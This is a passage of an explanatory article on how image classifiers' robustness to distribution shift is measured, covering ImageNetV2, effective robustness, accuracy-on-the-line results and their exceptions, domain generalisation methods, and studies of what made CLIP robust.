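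On this view, the network learned to use anything that predicted the label because its training rewarded that. Geirhos and colleagues treat adversarial examples as partly a consequence of this shortcut learning. Adversarial examples are still a problem, because a pattern that an attacker can reverse without anyone noticing is a poor basis for a decision, even if it predicts ordinary cases well.

### No missing rule

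The builders of an expert system can make it report when no rule matches a case, but an image classifier returns one of its categories however strange the image. Geirhos and colleagues show an abstract pattern that standard networks classified as a guitar with high certainty.

Rule systems could also fail without warning, as MYCIN did in McCarthy's cholera case. Killing the bacteria usually helps the patient, just as grass usually indicates a cow, but there are exceptions to both. After noticing the failure, MYCIN's builders could have added a rule about replacing fluids, but an engineer who discovers that a network relies on grass has no rule to edit. The engineer usually changes the training data, retrains the network and checks whether it has picked up a different shortcut.

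Disagreement between networks can be a sign that an input is unfamiliar, which provides some of the warning that a single network lacks. In D'Amour and colleagues' study, pairs of ResNet-50s disagreed on about 25 percent of ordinary photographs and about 51 percent of photographs from ObjectNet, which shows the same kinds of object in unusual positions and settings. Disagreement is less useful against adversarial examples, which can mislead several networks at once.

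## How robustness to distribution shift is measured

Researchers usually measure robustness by comparing a model's accuracy on examples from the training distribution with its accuracy on examples from a different distribution. The shift is synthetic if they create the second set by altering existing inputs, for example with noise or blur. A natural shift arises from how people collected the data, with the inputs left unedited.

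### The remade ImageNet test

By 2019, researchers had been tuning networks against the same ImageNet test photographs for most of a decade, and might have been fitting the networks to quirks of those photographs. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked for this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building a new test, ImageNetV2, as close to the old one as they could make it.

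The researchers took new photographs from Flickr, which had supplied the originals, using only those uploaded at around the same time. Online workers looked at grids of 48 candidates and selected the ones that showed a given category, following instructions based on the original ones. The researchers mixed in some of the original photographs to see how often workers selected them. They then chose 10,000 new ones that workers had selected at a similar rate and removed any wrong labels by hand.

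Every network did worse on the new test, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best network's accuracy fell from 82.9 to 72.2 percent, and AlexNet's fell from 56.5 to 44.0 percent. Sampling error can't explain these drops, since it is only about one point with 10,000 photographs.

If tuning to the old test had caused the drop, the newest networks should have gained less on the new test than on the old one. Instead, the results closely followed a straight line:

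new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A network with 70 percent on the old test would get about 57.5 percent on the new one, and a network with 80 percent would get about 68.6. Ten extra points on the old test went with about 11 more on the new one, and the ranking of the networks hardly changed. This is good evidence that years of progress on ImageNet were real. Recht and colleagues note that it doesn't rule out a kind of overfitting that lowered every network's score on the new test by about the same amount.

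A likelier explanation is that the new photographs were slightly harder. The researchers made another version of the test from the photographs that workers had selected most consistently, with an average selection rate of 93 percent, compared with 73 percent in the main version. On average, the networks scored 2.1 points higher on this version than on the original ImageNet test, but 11.8 points lower on the main version. Both versions contained correctly labelled photographs from the same pool, yet the networks' average scores on them differed by about as much as the whole range of accuracies among the CNNs that came after AlexNet.

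Recht, Roelofs and colleagues had already described accuracy figures themselves as "brittle" in an earlier CIFAR-10 study, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018). They used the word more loosely than McCarthy did, since a network whose accuracy drops from 83 to 72 percent hasn't collapsed.

### ImageNet-C, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and WILDS

ImageNet-C is the best-known benchmark for synthetic shift. It consists of ImageNet test photographs altered with noise, blur, simulated weather such as fog and snow, or digital distortion such as heavy compression, each at several strengths.

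ObjectNet contains images of objects in unusual positions and settings. It shares 113 categories with ImageNet, so researchers compare a network's accuracy on those categories in the two datasets.

ImageNet-A was selected from many labelled photographs in 200 ImageNet categories, downloaded from Flickr and other sites. It contains only the ones that a ResNet-50 got wrong.

WILDS is a collection of ten datasets from practical tasks. In one, a model learns from satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and is scored on its accuracy on images from 2016 to 2018 in the region of the world where it does worst. Another tests whether a model can identify animals in pictures from wildlife cameras in new places. A third, Camelyon17, tests whether a model can detect tumours in tissue samples from a new hospital. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) notes that even methods that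 excelled on synthetic tasks showed large losses of accuracy on WILDS.

### Effective and relative robustness

Accuracy after a shift can be a misleading measure of robustness, because a generally more accurate model will usually be more accurate there too. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) give an example in which model A falls from 80 to 75 percent under a shift and model B falls from 90 to 76 percent. B is still slightly more accurate after the shift, but it has lost 14 points and A only 5.

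Their solution was to compare each model with what its ordinary accuracy predicts. They call the difference effective robustness, ρ:

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

Here acc₁ is the model's accuracy on the ordinary test, acc₂ is its accuracy after the shift, and β(acc₁) is the baseline, the shifted accuracy expected of a standard model with the same ordinary accuracy. A model that exactly matches the baseline has an effective robustness of zero, even if it loses a lot of accuracy.

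To find the baseline, Taori and colleagues fitted a line to the results of standard models, which had trained only on ImageNet and had no special treatment to make them robust. A straight line through the raw percentages can give impossible answers. For instance, the formula for ImageNetV2 predicts an accuracy below zero for a model that gets 15 percent on the old test. The researchers therefore converted each accuracy a to a logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of being right:

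logit(a) = ln(a / (1 − a))

The straight line was fitted to the logits of the accuracies, and its predictions were converted back to percentages. On the logit scale, going from 98 to 99 percent counts as a much bigger improvement than going from 50 to 51 percent, which makes sense because going from 98 to 99 percent halves the number of errors.

In an invented baseline, the shift halves a standard model's odds of being right, which subtracts 0.69 from its accuracy on the logit scale. A model with 80 percent accuracy has odds of 4 to 1, which fall to 2 to 1, or 66.7 percent. At 90 percent accuracy, the odds fall from 9 to 1 to 4.5 to 1, or 81.8 percent.

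| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy after the shift | Invented baseline | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 66.7% | +8.3 points |
| B | 90% | 76% | 81.8% | −5.8 points |

Effective robustness alone doesn't show that a treatment is worth using. If a treatment had turned B into A, effective robustness would have risen by 14 points, but accuracy would have fallen on both tests. Taori and colleagues therefore also define relative robustness, τ, as the treated model's accuracy after the shift minus the untreated model's. In this case it is 75 − 76 = −1 point. A useful treatment has to make both measures positive.

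### Testing 204 models in 213 conditions

Taori and colleagues applied these measures to 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions, which included seven natural shifts and many kinds of noise, blur and adversarial attack. Most of the methods meant to make models robust produced little or no improvement in robustness to natural shifts.

Adversarial training shows why both measures are needed. In one test, networks had to classify the hardest frame from a short run of similar video frames. Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but those based on ResNet-50 had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points. Their accuracy fell less than expected between an ordinary frame and the hardest one, but it was so much lower on ordinary frames that a network trained without adversarial training still did better on the hardest frames.

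Robustness to synthetic shifts poorly predicted robustness on ImageNetV2. Across the nonstandard models, the correlation between the two was 0.24 for image corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks. But robustness to adversarial attacks had a correlation of 0.84 with robustness on the video test, perhaps because both involve changes that people barely notice.

Training on a synthetic shift didn't necessarily improve robustness to a natural one, even when robustness to the two was well correlated. Models that stayed accurate when brightness changed also tended to do better than expected on ImageNetV2, but training a network on brightened images gave it no clear advantage on that dataset.

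Only training on larger and more diverse datasets helped with several natural shifts, and the gains were small and inconsistent. In the best case on ImageNetV2, a network also trained on 300 million other images lost 7.5 points instead of the expected 8.6. Another network trained on the same 300 million images did slightly worse than the baseline. Cutting ImageNet's training set to as little as one thirty-second of its size lowered accuracy but didn't change effective robustness. This suggests that diversity matters more than quantity, although the experiment didn't test diversity directly.

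### Accuracy on the line

The baseline is useful only if ordinary accuracy predicts shifted accuracy well. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and found that it often does. R², which is 1 when every model falls exactly on the line, was 0.996 for ImageNetV2 and 0.984 for the satellite images in WILDS. Training a network for longer or on more images from the same source moved it along the line but not above it.

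Much older methods fell on the same line, including nearest neighbours, which gives a new image the label of the most similar training images. For their level of accuracy, deep networks were therefore no more fragile on these tests than simple statistical methods.

Recht and colleagues offered a possible explanation for such lines. Suppose that every image has a difficulty and every model has a skill s. If the difficulties follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, the model's accuracy is:

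accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

The function Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. Suppose one model scores 84.1 percent on a test, which is Φ(1), and another scores 97.7 percent, which is Φ(2). If a new test has harder images that lower the number inside Φ by 0.4 for every model, the first model drops to Φ(0.6), or 72.6 percent, and the second to Φ(1.6), or 94.5 percent. The weaker model loses more than 11 points and the better one about 3, but on the probit scale, which undoes Φ, both fall by 0.4, and a plot of new scores against old ones is still a straight line. The logit scale is very similar to the probit scale.

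The explanation assumes that the same images are hard for all models. This assumption fails for a model that relies on grass to recognise cows, because a cow on a beach is hard for that model and easy for one that relies on the animal itself.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that the rate at which pairs of networks agree also tends to follow a line, which may help engineers estimate accuracy after a shift when they have no labels for the new data. But *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current methods for predicting accuracy fail on datasets with strong shortcuts, where engineers most need a warning.

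### Where the line fails or slopes the other way

Miller and colleagues also found clear exceptions. On the tumour images in Camelyon17, models with 95 percent ordinary accuracy scored from about 50 to 95 percent on images from a new hospital. The task has only two possible answers, so the worst models did no better than guessing. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, and ordinary accuracy did not predict which models would still perform well despite those differences.

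Sometimes the models with the best ordinary accuracy do worst after a shift. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took networks already trained on Camelyon17 and retrained their last layer for one to ten passes through the data. For almost every network, versions with higher ordinary accuracy tended to have lower accuracy at the new hospital. The researchers also found inverse patterns in four of five other datasets. Earlier studies could easily have missed these patterns by comparing only networks trained for the same length of time. Developers often use ordinary accuracy to choose which version of a model to keep, and in these cases they would discard the version that works best after a shift.

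Shortcuts can reverse the slope. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can also reverse it.

Ordinary and shifted accuracy can be positively correlated across models on a whole dataset but negatively correlated on a large subset of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays to tell whether an X-ray showed anything abnormal, then tested them on a fifth. On the whole fifth collection, the correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy was 0.86. The researchers then used an algorithm to search for a subset with the most negative correlation possible, and found one of 55,000 of the 71,433 X-rays (77 percent) with a correlation of −0.60.

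The correlation can be negative in most of a collection and strongly positive overall. In an invented example, a better model is 2 points less accurate on 77 percent of the X-rays and 20 points more accurate on the other 23 percent, so its overall accuracy is about 3 points higher.

A search for negative correlations can also turn up flukes, so the researchers checked the subset with models that hadn't been used to choose it. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the X-rays that models most often got wrong showed only a weak one, so the subset wasn't just a collection of hard cases. Models with better overall performance did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs or an enlarged central chest area. Such subsets varied widely in size between datasets, and in one collection of photographs and drawings the largest was only 6 percent.

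Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says in MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* that the best model on average could be the worst for 6 to 75 percent of the new data. The correlations alone don't support a claim that strong. The researchers counted a subset if its correlation was −0.3 or lower, which means that better models tended to do worse on it, but not necessarily that the best model did worst.

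These exceptions make it harder to interpret the tests that produce a neat line. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that such tests don't properly measure reliance on shortcuts. If the cows in the new photographs are still mostly on grass, a model that relies on grass will do well. A strong upward line may therefore mean only that the shortcuts still work after the shift.

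An average score can be misleading even without a new dataset. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) describes a fake news detector with an average accuracy of 88.65 percent that classified 97.37 percent of military stories correctly but only 75 percent of science stories. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) examined 19 tests of language models and found that the average represented a model's performance across topics much better on some tests than on others. Reporting the score for the worst group, as WILDS does for satellite images, solves part of the problem, but someone has to know which groups to check.

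### Shifts of different strengths

Most tests of natural shifts treat a shift as either present or absent, but snow can dust a car or bury it. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, used an image generator to create pictures of 100 ImageNet categories with 14 kinds of change, including snow, fog and a cartoon style. For each category and change, they trained a set of small adjustments to the generator's weights:

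new weights = original weights + s × adjustments

Increasing s from zero gradually adds more snow to a picture that otherwise stays much the same.

The researchers tested more than 40 classifiers and found that their ranking could change with the strength of the shift. As pictures became more like paintings, a standard vision transformer, a network that compares patches of an image with one another, at first lost less accuracy than the other designs, but it lost more when the shift was strong. A carmaker that tested only in light snow could therefore choose a model that performs worse than the alternatives in heavy snow.

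Dünkel and colleagues also looked for each model's failure points, the lowest strength at which it gets a particular picture wrong. This comes closer than an average does to measuring brittleness in the sense of abrupt failure. Failures built up gradually as the strength of the snow increased, but most failures with the cartoon style occurred at a strength of around 1.5. The researchers suggest that models may have started choosing "comic book", an ImageNet category. If so, some of these failures are debatable, since a cartoon of a dog could reasonably come from a comic book.

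Strong changes to a generated picture can destroy the object in it. The researchers filtered out pictures that no longer showed the right category, but about 1 percent of the remaining pictures still didn't show it. A model may also fail because of a quirk of the generator rather than because of the snow.

### Weaknesses of the measures

Effective robustness depends on the baseline. If the invented shift reduced the odds of being right by a third instead of a half, model A's effective robustness would fall from 8.3 points to 2.3, although the model would be the same. Real baselines come from data, but standard models don't fall exactly on the line. GoogLeNet, a standard network from 2014, had an effective robustness of 1.0 point on ImageNetV2, almost the same as the 1.1 points of the network trained on 300 million extra images. Gains of this size are hard to distinguish from the usual scatter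 of standard models around the line.

The baseline is even less clear for foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then used for many tasks. The formula assumes that acc₁ is measured on the training distribution, but no single test set represents that distribution for a model trained on data from across the web. Miller and colleagues tested networks trained on ImageNet on CIFAR-10 and its remakes, without training them on CIFAR-10. The results fell on a different line from those of networks trained on CIFAR-10, with a smaller loss of accuracy, partly because the ImageNet networks had never been fitted to the original CIFAR-10 photographs. CLIP, which was trained on images and their captions, fell between the two lines.

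The relative corruption error, one of the scores for ImageNet-C, also uses a baseline, AlexNet. It divides the total increase in a model's errors across all corruption strengths by AlexNet's increase, so 0.6 means the model lost 60 percent as much accuracy as AlexNet did. But AlexNet gets only 56.5 percent of ordinary photographs right, so it can lose at most 56.5 percentage points, while a network that starts at 83 percent can lose up to 83. Dünkel and colleagues also use this score for their generated pictures.

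A test built from one model's mistakes can exaggerate how hard the task is. Taori and colleagues found that networks less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet did little better than chance on ImageNet-A, which was built from ResNet-50's mistakes. Among more accurate networks, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A. Swag, a test of common sense in language, also excluded questions that existing models answered easily. The best model initially scored 59 percent, compared with 85 percent for a human expert, but two months later BERT scored 86 percent. This rapid rise suggests that much of the original gap came from how the questions were selected.

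Blaming a drop in accuracy on the model also assumes that people would not have the same trouble. There is evidence that they don't on the remade tests. Recht and colleagues found that people did about equally well on the old and new CIFAR-10 images that were hardest for networks, and later researchers found the same for ImageNet and ImageNetV2. The case is less clear for ObjectNet because a critic found possible problems with its labels, though a large drop remained after allowing for them. For tumour samples, a fair comparison would require pathologists to examine slides from both hospitals.

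Finally, the training data may already contain the kind of image that is meant to be new in the test. ImageNet-R tests networks on paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet categories. Some models trained on extra data scored up to 29.1 points above the baseline, a far larger gain than on ImageNetV2. Several of the strongest were trained on a billion Instagram images, and Taori and colleagues could not tell how many of those were renditions. The gains would be much better evidence of robustness if there were few, because otherwise the models may simply have been trained on similar images.

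## What made image models more robust, and by how much

In Taori and colleagues' 2020 tests, only larger and more diverse training data helped with several natural shifts, and the gains were small. Some researchers were developing training methods specifically for distribution shift, but in 2021 OpenAI released a model that did far better than earlier ones without using any of those methods.

### Training methods designed for shift

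These methods need training data from several sources, such as photographs from different countries or tissue samples from different hospitals. Their developers hope a pattern that holds in every source will also hold in a new one.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, looks for features that allow one classifier to be the best possible in every source at once. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) defines this condition formally, and the training problem is:

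minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ), where the same w minimises Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) for every source e

Here Φ is the part of the network that turns an image into features, w is the classifier that turns the features into an answer, and Rᵉ is the average error on source e. Suppose grass indicates a cow 95 percent of the time in one country's photographs and 80 percent of the time in another's. The best classifier would give grass more weight in the first country than in the second, so no single classifier that uses grass is the best in both. If the animal's outline identifies it correctly 90 percent of the time in both countries, a classifier that uses only the outline meets the condition. IRM would therefore discard grass, even though it is the stronger clue in the first country.

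The exact problem is generally too hard to solve, so developers use approximations. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) notes that the main guarantee of success on new sources requires diverse enough training sources and a linear model, so it does not cover deep networks, which are nonlinear.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the error on whichever group of examples the model handles worst:

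minimise the maximum, over all groups g, of (average error on group g)

In the earlier cow and camel photographs, a model that relies on the background has an average error of 5 percent but misclassifies every cow on sand. Those cows have little effect on ordinary training because they make up only 2.5 percent of the photographs. Group DRO gives them more weight.

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) found in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that training a large network to minimise its error on the worst-performing group fails without further safeguards. The network can memorise the few training images of cows on sand, which brings its training error close to zero in every group and leaves little to improve. Limiting memorisation by penalising large weights or stopping training early raised accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points on three tasks. But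 developers have to define the groups in advance, so the method can't protect against a kind of image that nobody thought of.

### DomainBed

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with eight methods designed to handle distribution shift, including IRM and group DRO. Each of its seven datasets contained several kinds of images, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same objects. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained on all but one kind and measured accuracy on the one left out. They tried 20 combinations of settings for each method and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. They released the software as DomainBed.

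Ordinary training averaged 67.0 percent, IRM 66.0 and group DRO 65.5. The best method averaged 67.2, but its lead over ordinary training was too small to matter. Ordinary training also beat the best published result on each of four common datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected this was because they used a larger network, randomly cropped and recoloured the training images, and tuned the settings carefully. Earlier papers may therefore have compared new methods with a weak version of ordinary training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had both worked on the original IRM paper, so they had no obvious reason to make IRM look bad.

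Much of the problem lay in how settings were chosen. In Colored MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, colour helps predict the label, but the relationship changes between sources. When the researchers chose settings by accuracy on held-back images from the training sources, IRM and ordinary training both scored about 52 percent on the hidden source. When they used labelled images from the hidden source to choose settings, IRM scored 70.2 percent and ordinary training 58.5. IRM could produce a better network, but developers could not identify it using only images from the training sources. If they had labelled images from the new source, they could train on those images instead.

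DomainBed is strong evidence that the methods of 2020 had no general advantage on unfamiliar kinds of images, though it doesn't rule out better methods. It also doesn't contradict Sagawa and colleagues' gains, since the groups they tested on also appeared in training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also questioned whether the task was realistic, because someone who wanted to classify cartoons would find it easiest to collect and label a few.

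### How CLIP learns from captions

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million images and the text that accompanied them on the web. It has two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that turns a piece of text into a list of the same length. During training, CLIP has to pick which of 32,768 pieces of text belongs to a given image, according to OpenAI's announcement, *CLIP*. Training adjusts both networks so that an image's numbers become more similar to those of its own text and less similar to those of the other texts.

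To classify an image, a user writes a caption for each possible answer, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and CLIP picks the most similar. In a simplified example with lists of only two numbers, the image is (0.6, 0.8), the dog caption is (0.8, 0.6) and the cat caption is (1, 0). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives the similarity:

dog: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96

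cat: 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.60

CLIP therefore labels the image "dog". This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled examples of the task. To add a category, the user only has to write another caption, whereas an ordinary ImageNet network needs new training images and a new last layer.

### CLIP's results in 2021

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the CLIP paper, compares the best CLIP model with ResNet-101, a standard CNN with the same accuracy on ImageNet.

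| Test | ResNet-101 | CLIP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 (remade test) | 64.3% | 70.1% | 5.8 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch (black-and-white drawings) | 25.2% | 60.2% | 35.0 points |
| ObjectNet (unusual positions and settings) | 32.6% | 72.3% | 39.7 points |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and other renditions) | 37.7% | 88.9% | 51.2 points |
| ImageNet-A (photographs a ResNet-50 got wrong) | 2.7% | 77.1% | 74.4 points |

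The difference between CLIP and ResNet-101 is largest on ImageNet-A, but it is also the least informative there, because the test consists of images that a close relative of ResNet-101 misclassified. CLIP does better on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet because ImageNet-R has only 200 categories to choose from instead of 1,000. CLIP's advantage is smaller on ImageNetV2, the remade test, where it lost 6.1 points, about half of the 11.9 that ResNet-101 lost.

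Even so, no earlier method had produced gains like these on so many natural shifts. Averaged over seven of them, CLIP models closed up to 75 percent of the gap between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy on shifted ones. But OpenAI reported that CLIP classified only 88 percent of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 99.75 percent for people, although much simpler networks had read such digits accurately for decades. OpenAI gave this as an example of CLIP's poor performance on images its training data didn't cover.

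### Data or language?

CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways at once. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes of its robustness: the number of training images, the kinds of images, learning from captions, using captions to classify, and training by matching images with captions.

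The number of training images was unlikely to be what made the models more robust, because training on less of ImageNet had not changed effective robustness. Effective robustness is how much a model's accuracy on images that differ from its training data exceeds what its ordinary accuracy predicts.

To test the effect of language, the researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs, more than a third of the training set. They trained one group of networks on the photographs paired with this text, as in CLIP, and another on the same photographs with ordinary category labels. Both groups had roughly the same effective robustness on most natural shifts, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting training with the language half of OpenAI's model raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

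They then tried to get CLIP's robustness without its use of language. They trained a network on about 15 million images from a different Flickr collection, without the captions. To teach it categories, they labeled 11 percent of the images by searching the captions for ImageNet category names, and discarded the rest of the text. This network scored 35.7 percent on ImageNet and averaged 18.8 percent on the shifted tests. A CLIP model trained on all the images and captions scored 37.9 and 19.9 percent. The two models had similar effective robustness, which was higher than that of networks trained on ImageNet.

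Changing the captions used for classification produced no real gain in effective robustness in more than a hundred experiments. Neither did using training methods like CLIP's on ImageNet images.

Fang and colleagues concluded that the training distribution was almost entirely responsible for the gain in robustness. Language helped indirectly, since captions let developers use varied images from the web without paying people to label them. The experiments with identical images are convincing evidence that language was not the direct cause, but they are weaker evidence about what was special about the web images. The researchers attributed the gain to diversity, but the web images might also have included many that resembled the test images.

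### Removing images close to the tests

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) reports that 3.1 percent of the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch have near-duplicates in LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images from the web. Only 0.04 percent have near-duplicates in ImageNet's own training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M correctly classified up to 69 percent of the duplicated drawings, but only 35 percent of those with no close match.

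This correlation doesn't prove that the matches caused the higher accuracy, since common kinds of drawings might also be easier to classify. The researchers therefore removed the matches and retrained CLIP from scratch. For each test drawing, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that resembled the drawing more closely. The remaining data were no more similar to the test drawings than ImageNet was.

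One study started with about 201 million images, after removing duplicates from LAION and adding the ImageNet training set. The filter for ImageNet-Sketch removed 8.3 million of them, and CLIP's accuracy on the drawings fell from 50.2 to 44.8 percent. A network trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary images, would have scored about 14 percent. CLIP's advantage therefore shrank from roughly 36 points to 31, so about 85 percent of it remained. On ImageNet-R, a similar filter lowered accuracy from 72.9 to 69.5 percent.

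Near-copies of the test images therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's robustness. But the filter removed only these near-copies and left many other drawings in the data. A model that had never seen a particular drawing of a dog could still have learned from other drawings of dogs, or from drawings of cats and horses.

### Removing a whole visual style

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, tried to remove every drawing, painting and similar rendition. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as photographs, renditions or ambiguous, and used most of them to train models to sort the rest. Flat or simplified textures were the main sign of a rendition. They kept only the images that the models sorted with very high confidence, which left 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, because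 several mixed photographs with renditions.

Applied to the filtered data from 2023, the same models showed that at least 6.4 percent of the images were still renditions.

The researchers then trained CLIP on different sets of 57 million images:

| Training images | Average accuracy on photographs | Average accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
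| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When CLIP was trained without renditions, it kept less than half of its accuracy on them. The photographs-only set also lacked ambiguous images, such as collages, but adding only clear renditions restored accuracy to the level reached with the random sample, so the missing renditions were enough to account for the drop. The relative loss was about the same with 4 million training images as with 57 million. This makes it less likely that more photographs alone would solve the problem, though OpenAI's CLIP used about seven times as many images as the largest of these sets.

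The model trained only on photographs kept its gain on new photographs, with about the same effective robustness on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A as models trained on all kinds of images. On renditions, however, Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that CLIP had fallen to levels similar to ImageNet-trained networks.

### Extrapolating or having seen more

A model extrapolates if it can handle a kind of image that its training data lacked. A model can get the same score on a test of drawings by having trained on millions of drawings, so the score alone doesn't show whether it extrapolated. The difference hardly matters to someone who wants to sort drawings, but it matters a great deal to a hospital with a new type of scanner, whose images may not exist anywhere on the web.

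The filtering experiments suggest that CLIP did some of both. It recognised drawings well even when its training data had no close matches, which requires more than memorisation. It may have combined what it learned about dogs from photographs with what it learned about drawing from pictures of other things, although the 2023 study didn't test this directly. Most of the advantage disappeared when the whole style was missing from training. Photographs still helped a little, since models trained on more of them needed fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions.

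This also changes how to interpret the large gains on ImageNet-R in the 2021 comparison. Drawings and paintings were outside ImageNet's training distribution but well inside CLIP's. The model's abilities did improve, but much of the improvement came from expanding the training distribution rather than from performing better outside it.

### What fine-tuning can undo

Developers often fine-tune a foundation model, training it further on labelled examples of their own task, but this can make it less robust. OpenAI's researchers trained a new classifier on ImageNet's labelled photographs, using the features CLIP had learned. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4 percent, a gain that had taken the field about three years. But *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reports that average accuracy across seven natural shifts fell slightly, and CLIP lost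 almost all of its effective robustness. Accuracy rose by 5.8 points on ImageNetV2, whose photographs closely resemble the originals, but fell by 4.7 on ImageNet-R, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch.

The researchers did not claim to know why. One likely reason is that training on ImageNet favours any feature that improves accuracy on ImageNet, including shortcuts. If most lemons in the training photographs are on kitchen counters, the new classifier can gain accuracy by giving more weight to kitchens, and no training example penalises it for misclassifying a drawing of a lemon. When developers also retrain the deeper layers, the network can lose features that it needs only for drawings. Fang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which effective robustness fell almost continuously during fine-tuning.

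Averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning can restore some of the loss:

new weights = (1 − α) × original weights + α × fine-tuned weights

With α = 0.5, a weight that fine-tuning changed from 0.2 to 0.6 becomes 0.4. If fine-tuning changed only the last layer, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' scores. Suppose that for a drawing of a banana, the original model scores "banana" 5 points above "lemon", while the fine-tuned model scores "lemon" 2 points above "banana". The averaged model scores "banana" 1.5 points above "lemon". On an ordinary photograph, the fine-tuned model is usually more certain than the original, so its scores are more likely to decide the answer.

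In a deep network the two kinds of averaging no longer give identical results, but averaging the weights still tends to work because both models started from the same point. Two networks trained separately may use the same unit for different purposes, so averaging their weights usually produces a network that performs badly. Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues tested the method on CLIP in 2021. Accuracy on five shifted versions of ImageNet was 4 to 6 percentage points higher than with earlier methods, and accuracy on ImageNet also rose. The averaged model is no larger or slower than the original, but averaging can only recover abilities the original model already had.

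### A test built to lie outside web data

Noise, blur and heavy compression were new to networks trained on clean ImageNet photographs, but they are common in the web images used to train newer models. High scores on ImageNet-C therefore no longer prove that a model can handle unfamiliar distortions. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduced six distortions that are rare even in web data and applied each at five strengths to ImageNet photographs in 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and chair.

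A large vision transformer, trained on about two billion web images and then on ImageNet, got 99.8 percent of the undistorted photographs right. The researchers measured its accuracy on the distorted ones before and after fine-tuning it on other photographs with the same distortions.

| Distortion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers: patches of other images cover parts of the photograph | 24.6% | 67.4% |
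| Mosaic: small pictures of similar colour replace each tile | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines: bent line segments replace the photograph | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Geometric shapes: circles, stars and squares cover the photograph | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Glitched: segments and colours shift sideways | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard: squares alternate between light and dark | 88.2% | 97.8% |

The accuracy after fine-tuning shows that the distorted photographs still contained enough information to classify most of them. The model had not learned to use that information from billions of ordinary web images, but it did when fine-tuned on the relevant distortions.

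People also struggled with these distortions, so the drop from 99.8 to 24.6 percent doesn't by itself show severe brittleness. The researchers had set the strongest level of each distortion so that either people or a standard model would do no better than guessing. They tested 19 people in a laboratory and compared the best person with the best of 58 models on each distortion. The two did about equally well on mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, although people beat every model on the strongest lines. On the other three distortions, the best model did much better. A few years earlier, people had easily outperformed networks on distorted images.

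The comparison slightly favours the models, because people saw each image for only 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to answer. The models also reached their answers differently. In many cases, their mistakes overlapped with people's only a little more than chance would predict. Li and colleagues think the models probably used the background as a clue. A model that uses the surrounding water to recognise a boat behind stickers may fail when the boat is in a car park.

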